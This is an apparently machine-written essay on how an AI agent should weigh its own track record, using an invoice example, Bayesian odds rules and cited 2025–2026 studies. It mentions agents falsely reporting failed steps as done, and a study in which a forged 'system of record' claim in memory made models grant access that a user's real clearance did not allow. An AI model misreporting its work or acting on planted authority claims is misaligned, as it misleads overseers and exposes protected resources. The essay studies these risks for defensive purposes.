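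The reply seems right, and its distinction is useful for agents. The invoice agent may give itself credit for having added the lines with a calculator tool, because the tool call is in its context and doesn't depend on what the total was, but not for a total that "looks right". It also shouldn't rely much on its own remark that it worked carefully. The diner has some evidence of her own alertness, but an agent's remark about its care may just be more output from the process whose reliability is in question.

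### A perfect record at any reliability

Suppose an agent grades each answer by repeating the reasoning that produced it. It approves every answer, right or wrong, because the same mistake looks correct the second time. The table shows the results for twenty invoices, with a starting estimate of 0.90 given the same weight as ten cases.

| True reliability | Right answers, on average | Self-graded successes | Estimate if each counts in full |
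|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 20 | 0.967 |
| 0.90 | 18 | 20 | 0.967 |
| 0.60 | 12 | 20 | 0.967 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 20 | 0.967 |

The record is the same in every row, so it cannot help anyone tell the rows apart. More generally, let p be the agent's true reliability and r the chance that a wrong answer enters the record as a success. If right answers always enter as successes, the chance of a recorded success is

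p + (1 − p) × r.

When r is 1, the probability of success is 1 whatever p is. By Bayes' rule, a result that was certain under every hypothesis does not change the estimate. When r is 0, only right answers produce successes, so each success counts fully as evidence.

Most checks fall somewhere between. If m is the agent's current estimate of its reliability, a recorded success raises the probability that the particular answer was right from m to m / (m + (1 − m)r), whereas a confirmed success raises it to 1. The beta-binomial estimate moves in proportion to this rise, so a recorded success is worth

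m(1 − r) / (m + (1 − m)r)

of a confirmed one. With an estimate of 0.90, the value is 0.78 when r is 0.2, 0.47 when r is 0.5, and 0.18 when r is 0.8. For an agent that is usually right, it is always close to 1 − r.

In practice, self-grading can provide a little evidence. A model that rereads its work may notice a slip, which puts r a little below 1. For misunderstandings, r stays near 1 because the model is likely to repeat them when it grades itself.

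### How a real record gets inflated

Even a record that includes outside results can overstate an agent's reliability, often because some failures are silent. Suppose an agent processes 100 invoices and gets ten wrong, five too high and five too low. Suppliers complain when the firm underpays them but not when it overpays. If the agent counts every invoice without a complaint as a success, its record shows 95 successes and five failures. Half of its errors go unnoticed, so r is 0.5 and each invoice without a complaint counts as 0.47 of a success. The five complaints count in full because correct payments draw no complaints. The corrected record has 45 successes and five failures, which gives the true figure of 90%. Agents can also create silent failures by reporting a step as done when it failed without an error message.

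A check can also miss an error because the checker makes the same one. Suppose the agent writes a program to total invoices and also writes its tests. If it wrongly believes the listed prices already include tax, the program and the tests will both contain the mistake, and the program will pass. Say six in ten of the agent's errors are misunderstandings of this kind, which its tests never catch, and the rest are slips, which its tests catch nine times in ten. Then r is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.64, and a passed test is worth about a third of a confirmed success. Running the same tests again adds no evidence. Tests written by a second copy of the same model from the same instructions could easily contain the same misunderstanding.

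A record can mislead even when every success in it is genuine. Suppose 80 of 100 invoices are easy, and the agent gets 98% of those right but only 60% of the other 20. Its overall reliability is about 90%, but if supplier statements arrive only for the easy invoices, the record will show 98%. Giving each success less weight wouldn't fix this, because the supplier statements are correct. The risk is greater if the agent chooses which answers to check, since it may pick the ones that are simple to verify. Checking a modest number of randomly chosen invoices would be a better guide to its overall reliability than checking any number of easy ones.

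Failed attempts can also drop out of the record, especially when an agent condenses a long history, because it may keep the solution and omit the attempts that led to it. Suppose an agent gets a type of task right 60% of the time, an outside check tells it when it has failed, and it may try three times. If the attempts are independent, it ends up with a correct answer on 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, of tasks. A log that keeps only final results will show 94%, and one that also leaves out abandoned tasks will show 100%. The 94% is accurate for the agent working with the check, but on a task with no check, the agent submits its first answer and is right only 60% of the time.

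### How memory systems turn remarks into facts

An agent has to know who or what confirmed a recorded success to discount it properly, and stored notes can lose this information. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) studied memory software that condenses conversations into short facts. The test agent controlled access to files and other resources, and could grant a request, deny it, or escalate it when unsure. A user, Alice, had only the lowest clearance, "viewer", but a casual message claimed that she was now an admin.

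Kwon gave this message in five wordings to two memory products, mem0 and LangMem. Both turned every wording into a plain statement such as "Alice was promoted to admin last week", with no sign that it rested on someone's passing remark. A control system that stored messages word for word kept the original phrasing. The five messages were casual, but none contained a word like "probably", so the products removed the source of the claim more than any stated doubt. A smaller test of another product, Zep, used wordings that did express doubt. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact in twelve tries, but it did so with "rumor has it" in eleven of twelve.

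Kwon then put different wordings of the false claim directly into the context of five models and measured how often the models granted requests that Alice's real clearance did not allow.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "A user states" | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
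| Forged "system of record" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Reportedly" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| "Probably" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The 0.81 figure depends on the mix of requests, because the models granted whatever an admin would be allowed. How certain the claim sounded mattered, but its source made little difference. Three of the five models date from 2024, and a newer one, GPT-5.4, was much better at discounting hearsay.

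The problem can arise without deception. In some test sessions, Alice had been an admin but later lost that status, and the change never reached the memory system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrongly granted 69% of requests when using mem0's notes and 75% when using LangMem's. It granted none when the same conversation included the correction.

Adding an "unverified" label to mem0's confident note lowered wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. Telling the models not to trust the note made them escalate every request, even when the note was correct. Instructing the memory software to preserve expressions of doubt cut wrong grants on hedged remarks from 45% to 10%. The agent still acted on well-founded remarks. When three of the models could also consult a directory listing Alice's real clearance, they made no wrong grants and escalated nothing. The directory was always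 right in this test, so the result doesn't show what would happen with two unreliable sources.

Kwon tested constructed cases about a user's clearance, not an agent's notes on its own answers. Still, similar rewriting could easily turn "I think the total for invoice 7 is right, but the statement hasn't arrived" into "Invoice 7: total correct". It is safer to include the doubt in the claim, as in "The agent calculated €4,310 for invoice 7; nobody has compared this with the supplier's statement." Since the models also accepted a forged source as genuine, a note that an answer was confirmed should include something a later step can look up, such as the statement's number. It would be safer still if the software that received the statement, rather than the agent, wrote the entry.

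### How much each success should count

A recorded success should count for about 1 − r, where r is the probability that the same entry would appear if the answer had been wrong. The table applies the exact formula to the examples above, at an estimate of 0.90.

| Entry in the record | r | Worth, in confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|
| Total matched the supplier's statement | about 0 | 1 |
| No complaint, where half of errors draw one | 0.5 | 0.47 |
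| Passed the agent's own tests | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Agent reread its work and approved it | about 1 | about 0 |
| "Correct", with no sign of who checked | unknown | 0 |

The middle values depend on the assumed errors, so a firm should measure r for its own checks. It can plant wrong totals and count how many pass the checks, although planted errors may be easier to catch than the agent's own. Until the firm has measured r, it is prudent to treat it as 1.

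Several checks on one answer should count as one success at most. A success should raise the agent's estimate of its reliability only for the kind of case it came from. Confirmed failures count in full, and a failed first attempt should stay in the record even if a later attempt succeeded.

If the invoice agent's twenty successes are five matches with supplier statements, six passes on its own tests, and nine approvals of its own work, they count as 5 + 6 × 0.34 + 9 × 0, or about seven confirmed successes. The estimate then rises from 0.90 to 0.941, instead of the 0.967 it would reach with twenty confirmed successes. Two more matches with supplier statements would add about as much as all six passed tests.

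## How to weigh one's own conclusion against a tool or a warning

On the twenty-first invoice, the agent's total is €4,310 and the ledger's is €4,130. The twenty confirmed successes raised the agent's estimate of its own reliability, but its next step should also depend on how often the ledger is right. Suppose the ledger is right 95% of the time, according to the firm's audits.

### The odds rule

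Take the simplest case first, in which one of the two totals must be right and the agent and the ledger make their mistakes independently. Before the streak, the agent's reliability is 0.90. On average, 1,000 invoices then divide like this:

| | Ledger right | Ledger wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 855 | 45 |
| Agent wrong | 95 | 5 |

Because there are only two possible answers, the agent and the ledger give the same answer when both are wrong. They disagree on 140 invoices, and the agent is right on 45 of those, or 32%.

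If p is the agent's reliability and t is the tool's, the chance that the agent is right in a conflict is

p(1 − t) / (p(1 − t) + (1 − p)t).

Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − p)(1 − t) gives

A / (A + T), where A = p/(1 − p) and T = t/(1 − t).

A and T are each source's odds of being right, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. The agent's odds are 9 and the ledger's are 19, so the agent's chance of being right is 9/(9 + 19), or 9/28.

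*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) proposes a formula that gives the same result. It combines two people's probabilities p and q for the same claim: pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)). A ledger that is 95% reliable in favor of €4,130 gives €4,310 a probability of 0.05, so q is 0.05. Many philosophers have discussed averaging the two probabilities instead, which would give the agent's total 47.5%. Averaging also goes wrong when the sources agree, because it would give a total that both support 92.5%, less than the ledger's 95% alone. The formula gives 99.4%. Easwaran and colleagues offer it as a shortcut that matches Bayes' rule under simple assumptions, and they don't expect it to give reasonable results everywhere.

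The rule extends to any number of independent sources. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that a group choosing between two equally likely answers is right most often if each member's vote is weighted in proportion to the logarithm of the odds that the member is right. In their example, two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the best members alone, while a weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. The weighted vote follows the two best members when they agree and otherwise goes with the majority of the other three.

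A third source could also change which total the invoice agent should trust. If a purchase order that is right 80% of the time also shows €4,310, the odds for that total become 9 × 4 = 36 against the ledger's 19, and its chance of being right rises to 65%. If one total was more plausible before the agent consulted any source, the agent multiplies in those prior odds too, as *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes for panels of model judges.

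### Resolving the twenty-first invoice

The streak changes the agent's odds by an amount that depends on its prior strength.

| Record | Agent's odds | Ledger's odds | Chance the agent is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the streak | 9 | 19 | 32% |
| 20 successes, prior worth 10 cases | 29 | 19 | 60% |
| 20 successes, prior worth 100 cases | 11 | 19 | 37% |
| 20 successes, prior worth 1,000 cases | 9.2 | 19 | 33% |
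| 20 successes each, agent's prior worth 10 cases and ledger's worth 20 | 29 | 39 | 43% |

The agent should narrowly prefer its own total under the weakest prior, but it should still prefer the ledger's under either of the stronger ones. A prior worth 10 cases contains one imaginary failure, so each success adds 1 to the agent's odds of being right, and ten successes in a row make those odds equal to the ledger's. A prior worth 1,000 cases contains 100 imaginary failures, so the agent would need 1,000 successes in a row to reach the same odds.

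The last row of the table assumes that someone has also compared the ledger with the supplier statements for the first twenty invoices and found it right every time. If the ledger's prior was worth 20 cases, its odds rise from 19 to 39, and the agent's chance of being right in the conflict is 43% instead of 60%. A longer streak for both would not put the agent ahead, because after n successes each, the agent's odds are 9 + n and the ledger's are 19 + n. The agent's chance approaches 50% but never reaches it.

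When the agent and the tool conflict, the agent's record therefore matters relative to the tool's. An agent that has its own successes in context but no record of the tool's will tend to trust itself too much, especially if the invoices were easy enough for both to get right. The strength of the tool's prior also matters. If the firm's audits counted as 1,000 cases, twenty more successes would raise the ledger's odds only to 19.4, and the agent's chance would be back to 60%.

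Invoice totals have more than two possible values, so the two sources can disagree and both be wrong. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) gives a formula that multiplies each source's odds by the number of possible wrong answers. This number is the same for both sources, so the comparison between them doesn't change. If mistakes are spread over many possible totals, the 60% case becomes 59% for the agent, 39% for the ledger and 2% for neither.

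All this requires the agent to weigh a source's reliability correctly, but *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that models respond to a source's stated accuracy far less than they should under Bayes' rule.

### Evidence about the particular conflict

The calculation so far uses the agent's average reliability, but some invoices are harder than others. If the agent's confidence is well calibrated and it is 99% confident in this total, its odds are 99 to 1, and the chance that it is right when the ledger disagrees is 84%. If the scan is blurred and its confidence is 70%, that chance falls to 11%. This works only if the agent is reliably more confident in totals it gets right than in totals it gets wrong. An agent that was 99% confident in every total would override the ledger every time they disagreed.

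The two totals, €4,310 and €4,130, differ by a swap of two digits, which is also evidence about which one is wrong. Suppose staff type the ledger entries by hand, and half of the ledger's errors are swaps like this, compared with one in twenty of the agent's. Swaps would then account for 22.5 of the 45 cases per 1,000 in which only the ledger is wrong, but fewer than five of the 95 in which only the agent is wrong. Even before the streak, the agent's total would have an 83% chance of being right.

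Adam Elga's "equal weight view" of disagreement allows for this kind of evidence. Despite its name, the view gives both sides equal weight only if they are equally reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, the view is that people should be as confident in their answer as they would have been, before thinking the question through, of being right in a disagreement under these circumstances. The circumstances can include whether the question invites a mistake that one side is especially likely to make. The invoice agent could have worked out before seeing any invoice that swapped digits would point to a typing error, so it isn't using its own total to discredit the ledger.

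### Errors that the agent and the tool share

Independent errors are the rule's most doubtful assumption. The agent and the ledger might both get their figures from the same faulty scan, or the tool might itself be a language model. Let a be the agent's error rate, b the tool's, and s the chance that both are wrong. With two possible answers, the chance that the agent is right in a conflict is

(b − s) / ((b − s) + (a − s)).

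Before the streak, a is 0.10 and b is 0.05. If the errors are independent, s is 0.005 and the formula gives the agent a 32% chance of being right in a conflict, as before. If s is 0.04, the chance falls to 14%. Shared errors produce agreement, so they don't appear in conflicts. Most of the ledger's errors are now shared, while the agent still makes many errors of its own. Shared errors therefore increase the advantage of the more reliable source in conflicts, and after a long enough streak that source could be the agent.

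Agreement also becomes less reassuring when the agent and the ledger share errors. A total they agree on is wrong 0.6% of the time if their errors are independent, but 4.3% of the time if the shared error rate is 0.04. The agent can't detect these shared errors by checking the ledger because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, consistent shared errors leave no contradiction to find.

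Language models often make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine model judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge.

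Other results seem more favorable to second opinions. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. But by the usual measure, the errors of two verifiers that each erred independently on 15% of cases would overlap by about 8%, so these figures don't show that the models err independently.

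A second copy of the agent's own model is a particularly weak check. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each one. The models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were.

A firm doesn't have to estimate s if it keeps a record of settled conflicts. If the agent was right in 12 of 40 past conflicts with the ledger, then 30% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that it is right in the next one, whatever caused the errors. The agent can't compile this record alone, because marking each conflict as the ledger's mistake would be bootstrapping.

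### When another check is worth its cost

Before choosing between the two totals, the agent could ask someone to phone the supplier. Suppose the call always gives the right answer, and entering the wrong total costs the firm €180, the difference between the two. The call is then worth €180 multiplied by the chance that the total the agent would otherwise enter is wrong.

Before the streak, the best choice is the ledger's total, which is wrong 32% of the time, so a call is worth up to €58. After the streak, with a prior worth ten cases, the best choice is the agent's own total, which is wrong 40% of the time, so a call is worth up to €71. The streak makes a call more valuable because it brings the two totals closer to equally likely to be right.

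An imperfect check is worth consulting only if its result could change the decision. Before the streak, the ledger's total is 68% likely to be right. A second database that is right 60% of the time is too unreliable to overturn that total, so consulting it alone is worth nothing. A database that is right 90% of the time would cut the chance of a mistake from 32% to 10%, which is worth about €40.

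Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, apply this principle to agents that act on stored notes. In their example, an agent has a sixty-day-old shipping address with a recorded confidence of 0.72. It can send printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. As the cost of a mistake rises, the best choice can change from acting without a check to checking first, and then to declining without a check.

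If a mistake would be expensive enough, the agent should decline without checking, because the check can be wrong. Suppose there is a 28% chance that the address is wrong, not shipping costs €10, and a €1 check is right 95% of the time. The agent should ship without checking if a mistake would cost less than about €15, and check first if it would cost between €15 and €427. Above that, the risk that remains after the check confirms the address is too high to justify paying for the check, so the agent should decline at once.

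In simulated tasks, a system that Wang and colleagues built on this principle spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither caused harm by wrongly allowing an action. But the system was very cautious and allowed only 44% of the proposed actions.

The invoice agent must also decide whether to look up the twenty-second invoice before it knows of any conflict. Assume again that there are two possible totals, errors are independent, a mistake costs €180, and a €10 phone call settles each conflict. Before the streak, looking up 1,000 invoices would uncover 95 of the agent's mistakes and save €17,100. The 140 phone calls would cost €1,400, so each lookup is worth up to €15.70. After the streak, with the prior weighted as ten cases, each lookup is worth up to €4.90. A good record can justify fewer routine lookups, but an agent that finds a conflict may have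 more reason than before to settle it.

This calculation treats each invoice separately. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, show that considering only the current step is enough if a check affects neither future errors nor what the agent later learns. But a lookup adds to the record of both the agent and the ledger, so it is worth somewhat more than €4.90.

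Anand and Singh also derive a condition for choosing a more expensive check. When the step itself adds no new errors, the extra cost is worthwhile if it's no more than

cost of a mistake × chance of an error in the input × extra share of errors caught.

With a 10% chance of an error, a check that catches 95% of errors is worth up to €6.30 more than one that catches 60%. If the cheaper check shares a fault with the work it tests, it catches a smaller share of errors just when the agent needs it. The results come from a mathematical model and simulations, so they don't measure how often this happens in real agents.

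Models can do this kind of reasoning when given the probabilities. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B a game in which one of several boxes held a prize. The model could open a box, which reduced the reward, or commit to a guess. When given each box's probability of holding the prize, it could follow the best policy. For factual questions, the best policy is to search first if the chance of being right after a search, multiplied by the fraction of the reward left after searching, is at least the chance of being right without one. If a search reduces the reward by 10% and leads to a right answer 95% of the time, an agent should answer from memory only when it is more than 85.5% confident.

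On those questions, the model's stated confidence was too inaccurate to use directly, with a calibration error (ECE) of 0.618. Ding and colleagues fitted a correction to past results, which lowered the error to 0.029. The model balanced cost and accuracy better when they gave it the corrected figures.

### Warnings about the agent's own reasoning

Some evidence counts against an agent's answer without supporting another one. Suppose a monitoring program warns that totals the agent reached this way have often been wrong, but doesn't offer a different total. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has reasoned or is able to reason. First-order evidence bears directly on the question, as the lines of the invoice do. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, contrasts higher-order evidence with an updated weather forecast, which can give someone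 reason to change their mind without suggesting that they reasoned badly before.

In a standard example, a pilot named Aisha calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and her instrument readings strongly support this. She then notices that she is flying at an altitude where lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's reasoning without the pilot feeling it, and where pilots get such calculations right only half the time. Should she still be confident that she has enough fuel?

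One answer is that Aisha's belief should yield to the warning, and Richard Feldman, David Christensen and Sophie Horowitz defend views of this kind. Setting out over the Pacific would be reckless, and it would be dogmatic for her to argue that she must be unaffected because her calculation came out right. But it is hard to explain how the warning can have this effect when it isn't evidence about fuel. Whiting's *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* describes a detective whose clues suggest that the butler is innocent, and whose assistant says it would be irrational to believe this. The assistant might add that believing the butler guilty would be irrational too, so the remark isn't evidence of guilt. Christensen accepts that the most rational response to such evidence can violate some epistemic ideal.

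Others hold that Aisha should keep her conclusion despite the warning. Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, argues that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." On his view, if Aisha's instruments make it rational to believe that she has enough fuel, she can't rationally conclude that this belief is irrational. Declan Smithies argues that an ideal reasoner would ignore misleading warnings. The obvious objection is that Aisha isn't an ideal reasoner and may have passengers. Claire Field, in *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017), rejects Titelbaum's thesis and argues that people can be rationally mistaken about rationality, as they can about other subjects.

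Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Allen Coates and Brian Weatherson have defended versions of another view, that a person can rationally keep a belief while accepting the warning about it. Aisha could rationally believe that she has enough fuel and also that her evidence probably doesn't support this belief. Philosophers call this combination epistemic akrasia. Lasonen-Aarnio argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014) that if warnings could defeat beliefs, the correct rules would sometimes conflict, requiring a person both to believe something and to suspend judgment about it. Allowing both attitudes avoids this conflict but leads to strange behavior. Whiting's detective might release the butler because he is innocent, while advising colleagues to prevent the release because it is irrational to believe he is innocent.

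When an agent has only the warning's track record to go on, the first view gives the most useful advice. The agent then applies the odds rule using its reliability in cases that drew this warning. If its totals were right in 60% of those cases, its odds are 1.5, and its chance of being right when it disagrees with the ledger is 7%. Its twenty earlier successes are little help if none of them drew such a warning.

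Even Lasonen-Aarnio, who thinks a belief can remain justified despite a warning, criticizes people who keep it. Credible warnings are usually right, so a habit of ignoring them leads to more errors than a habit of following them. Ignoring only the misleading warnings would work better still, but people would have to be sensitive to mistakes they had failed to notice, which Lasonen-Aarnio thinks they normally can't be.

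### When a reliable critic should not have a veto

Agolli argues that an AI agent might be able to do it. In Agolli's main example, an agent has concluded on good grounds that some software contains a security flaw. A reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this are usually defective, but doesn't identify an error in this one. The agent's self-assessment, the part of it that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning. Should the agent then drop its conclusion?

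Agolli imagines 1,000 such warnings, of which 900 are accurate and 100 are misleading. Keeping a conclusion scores +1 if the reasoning behind it was sound and −1 if it wasn't, while dropping a conclusion scores 0. An agent that always keeps its conclusion therefore scores 100 − 900 = −800, while one that always drops it scores 0. If these are the only options, following the warnings is better.

Now suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones, but its self-assessment cannot use it. If the agent keeps its conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones and scores +50.

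The self-assessment has information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on the reasoning. Agolli divides the cases as follows:

| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

Giving the self-assessment a veto would lower the score from 50 to 37, even though the self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. The veto would make a difference only in the 101 cases where the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those.

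A judge that is reliable on average may not be reliable when it disagrees with another good judge, because disagreements aren't a random sample of cases. In each one, at least one judge has made an unusual mistake. The ledger, for example, is right on 95% of all invoices but on only 40% of those where it conflicts with an agent that is right 96.7% of the time.

The self-assessment's rejections are still useful for deciding what to check. Suppose the agent will report the 140 conclusions it has kept, with right and wrong reports scored as before. Each check subtracts 0.2 from the score and stops the report if the conclusion is unsound. Reporting everything unchecked scores 50, and checking everything scores 67. Checking only the 101 conclusions that the self-assessment rejected scores 73.8, because nearly all the others are sound. Agolli therefore proposes that a negative self-assessment should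 prompt scrutiny, and should be treated as a veto only if there is evidence that the veto improves the decisions it would change.

A conflict between an agent's conclusion and its self-assessment doesn't show which one to correct. Agolli also describes an auditing agent that infers a double payment from two ledger entries with the same identifier, even though this ledger reuses identifiers. The agent correctly flags the problem in its self-assessment but keeps its conclusion. From the outside, this conflict looks just like the one about the security flaw, but here the agent should drop its conclusion. Training an agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree could therefore make it worse. For instance, it could learn to approve whatever it has already decided.

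The example depends heavily on its numbers. Because nine in ten warnings are accurate, relying on the signal alone beats dropping every conclusion that draws a warning only if the signal is more than nine times as likely in sound cases as in unsound ones. Here it is 19 times as likely. If the signal were present in 12% of unsound cases instead of 5%, following it would score −13. With the original signal, the score would be −40 if keeping an unsound conclusion lost three times as many points as keeping a sound one gained. In both cases, the agent would do better to drop every conclusion that draws a warning. Agolli also assumes particular frequencies for the self-assessment's information, a self-assessment that approves conclusions at better than even odds, and a check that uses few resources and is always right.

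No study has yet shown that a real agent has such a signal. The closest evidence that Agolli cites is from Orgad and colleagues (2025), who trained classifiers on a model's internal states. On one set of questions, a classifier separated the model's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 when they asked the model whether its answer was true. But the classifiers worked poorly on other sets of questions, and they detected correct answers rather than sound reasoning. The two can differ because a model can be right by luck or reason soundly from misleading information to a wrong answer.

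Researchers also haven't measured whether such a signal affects which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning, even when the model can't use the signal to assess itself. Agolli proposes testing this with investigations whose soundness is known, and with warnings that vary separately in whether they are correct, how reliable their source has been and how forcefully they are worded. Until such tests find a strong enough signal, an agent has no good reason to assume it can tell which credible warnings to ignore.

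## What past results do to a model's accuracy and confidence

The calculations so far assume that an agent's record measures its reliability without changing it. That may be wrong for a language model, because the record is part of the text the model uses to produce its next answer. Past answers can make the next one more or less likely to be right. They can also change the model's confidence, though not necessarily in the same direction or by the same amount.

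### Errors in the history lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studies a long task in which every step is easy. The model gets a list that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, it gets one word and has to look up the number, add it to a running total and write the new total. A turn counts as correct if the model changes its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake doesn't make every later turn count as a mistake.

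All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, half of the runs would have no mistakes after 68 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so length explains part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

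Larger models stayed more accurate as the number of turns grew. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion weights, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But errors in the history lowered their accuracy too. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will continue an error-filled history with more errors, and that larger models are better at this kind of prediction.

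The effect disappeared in thinking models, which learn in training to reason at length before they answer. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. One possible cause is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, weakens its tendency to continue patterns in the text. Another is that the application drops the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn fresh. Asking other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking them to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results.

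Most strong agents now use thinking models, so self-conditioning may matter less for them than for earlier agents, but the evidence for this comes from a single model family on one artificial task. Sinha and colleagues also read failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These are rough judgments, and without successful runs for comparison, they don't show that earlier mistakes caused later ones.

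The experiment is also limited evidence about the effect of successes. The models were never told which of their past answers were right, so they were reacting to the answers themselves and not to feedback on them. And because the experiment compared a correct history with a faulty one, it doesn't show that a correct history is better than none.

Still, in a model that self-conditions, a streak predicts further success partly because the context contains no mistakes to imitate. This is one reason the order of results can matter. If a wrong total stays in the invoice agent's context and makes the next total less reliable, the agent should lower its estimate of its reliability by more than the beta-binomial update implies.

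A single wrong value in a model's history can also persist. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers, or flag the record as a duplicate. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one count in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. When every later message included the true count, it recovered within two steps in all 20 runs.

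An agent that keeps its own tally of successes could carry an error forward in the same way, which is another reason for the surrounding software to keep the tally. Serval's results also suggest that an agent's abilities decline at different rates. Error rates for copying and adding stayed similar throughout, while false reports of duplicates rose from 1 in 3,860 new records during the first 200 steps to 39 in 3,740 during the rest. Recent success at adding up invoices would therefore be poor evidence that such an agent can still recognize invoices it has already paid.

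### Failed calls and long runs

Labeling a past action as a failure does not always stop a model from repeating it. When a tool call fails, the application usually keeps the call and its error message in the context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested how this affects six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. Given four candidate calls, the models assigned the failing one a probability of 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 after it failed. When the models wrote their most likely next call, it exactly matched the failed one in 19% of cases, compared with none before the attempt.

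Gumaan separated the effect of the call's text from the effect of the news that it had failed. To do this, he also measured the probability P of the same call after a neutral message that acknowledged it without saying whether it had worked:

log P(after failure) − log P(before) = [log P(after neutral) − log P(before)] + [log P(after failure) − log P(after neutral)].

The first bracket, the effect of having the call in the context, accounted for 83% of the increase. The second, the effect of the error message, was small. The message made a repeat slightly more likely for tool calls and slightly less likely for program repairs. Replacing the exact call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase, but telling the model not to repeat the call did not help. Deleting the failed attempt and trying again made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because this restored the context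 that had produced the mistake.

These models are far smaller than the ones companies use as agents, so the effect may be larger or smaller in those agents. The result does show that a model can copy an entry in a record regardless of the verdict beside it.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, used 10,664 runs to measure decline in nine models, most of them from 2024. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, calling a tool at each one. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen. A steep drop is expected even if accuracy per step stays constant, because small chances of error add up over many steps. But across Mittal's long runs, average accuracy per step also fell, from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Some of this fall may come from early mistakes that spoiled the steps depending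 on them, rather than from the models getting worse.

Sinha and colleagues found that models did better on the running-total task when their context held only the most recent turns, but in Mittal's tasks a shortened context made the decline steeper. This is probably because the tasks require different information. A running total depends only on the previous total and the new number, so dropping older turns loses little, whereas Mittal's models seem to have lost earlier work that they still needed. Clearing an agent's history to remove its mistakes could also remove work it still needs.

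### Earlier turns can shorten reasoning and raise confidence

Earlier turns can affect a thinking model even if they contain no mistakes and have nothing to do with the current question. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five such models on olympiad mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. Each question came either alone or after irrelevant material, such as a long extract from Shakespeare's plays or an earlier turn about a different problem.

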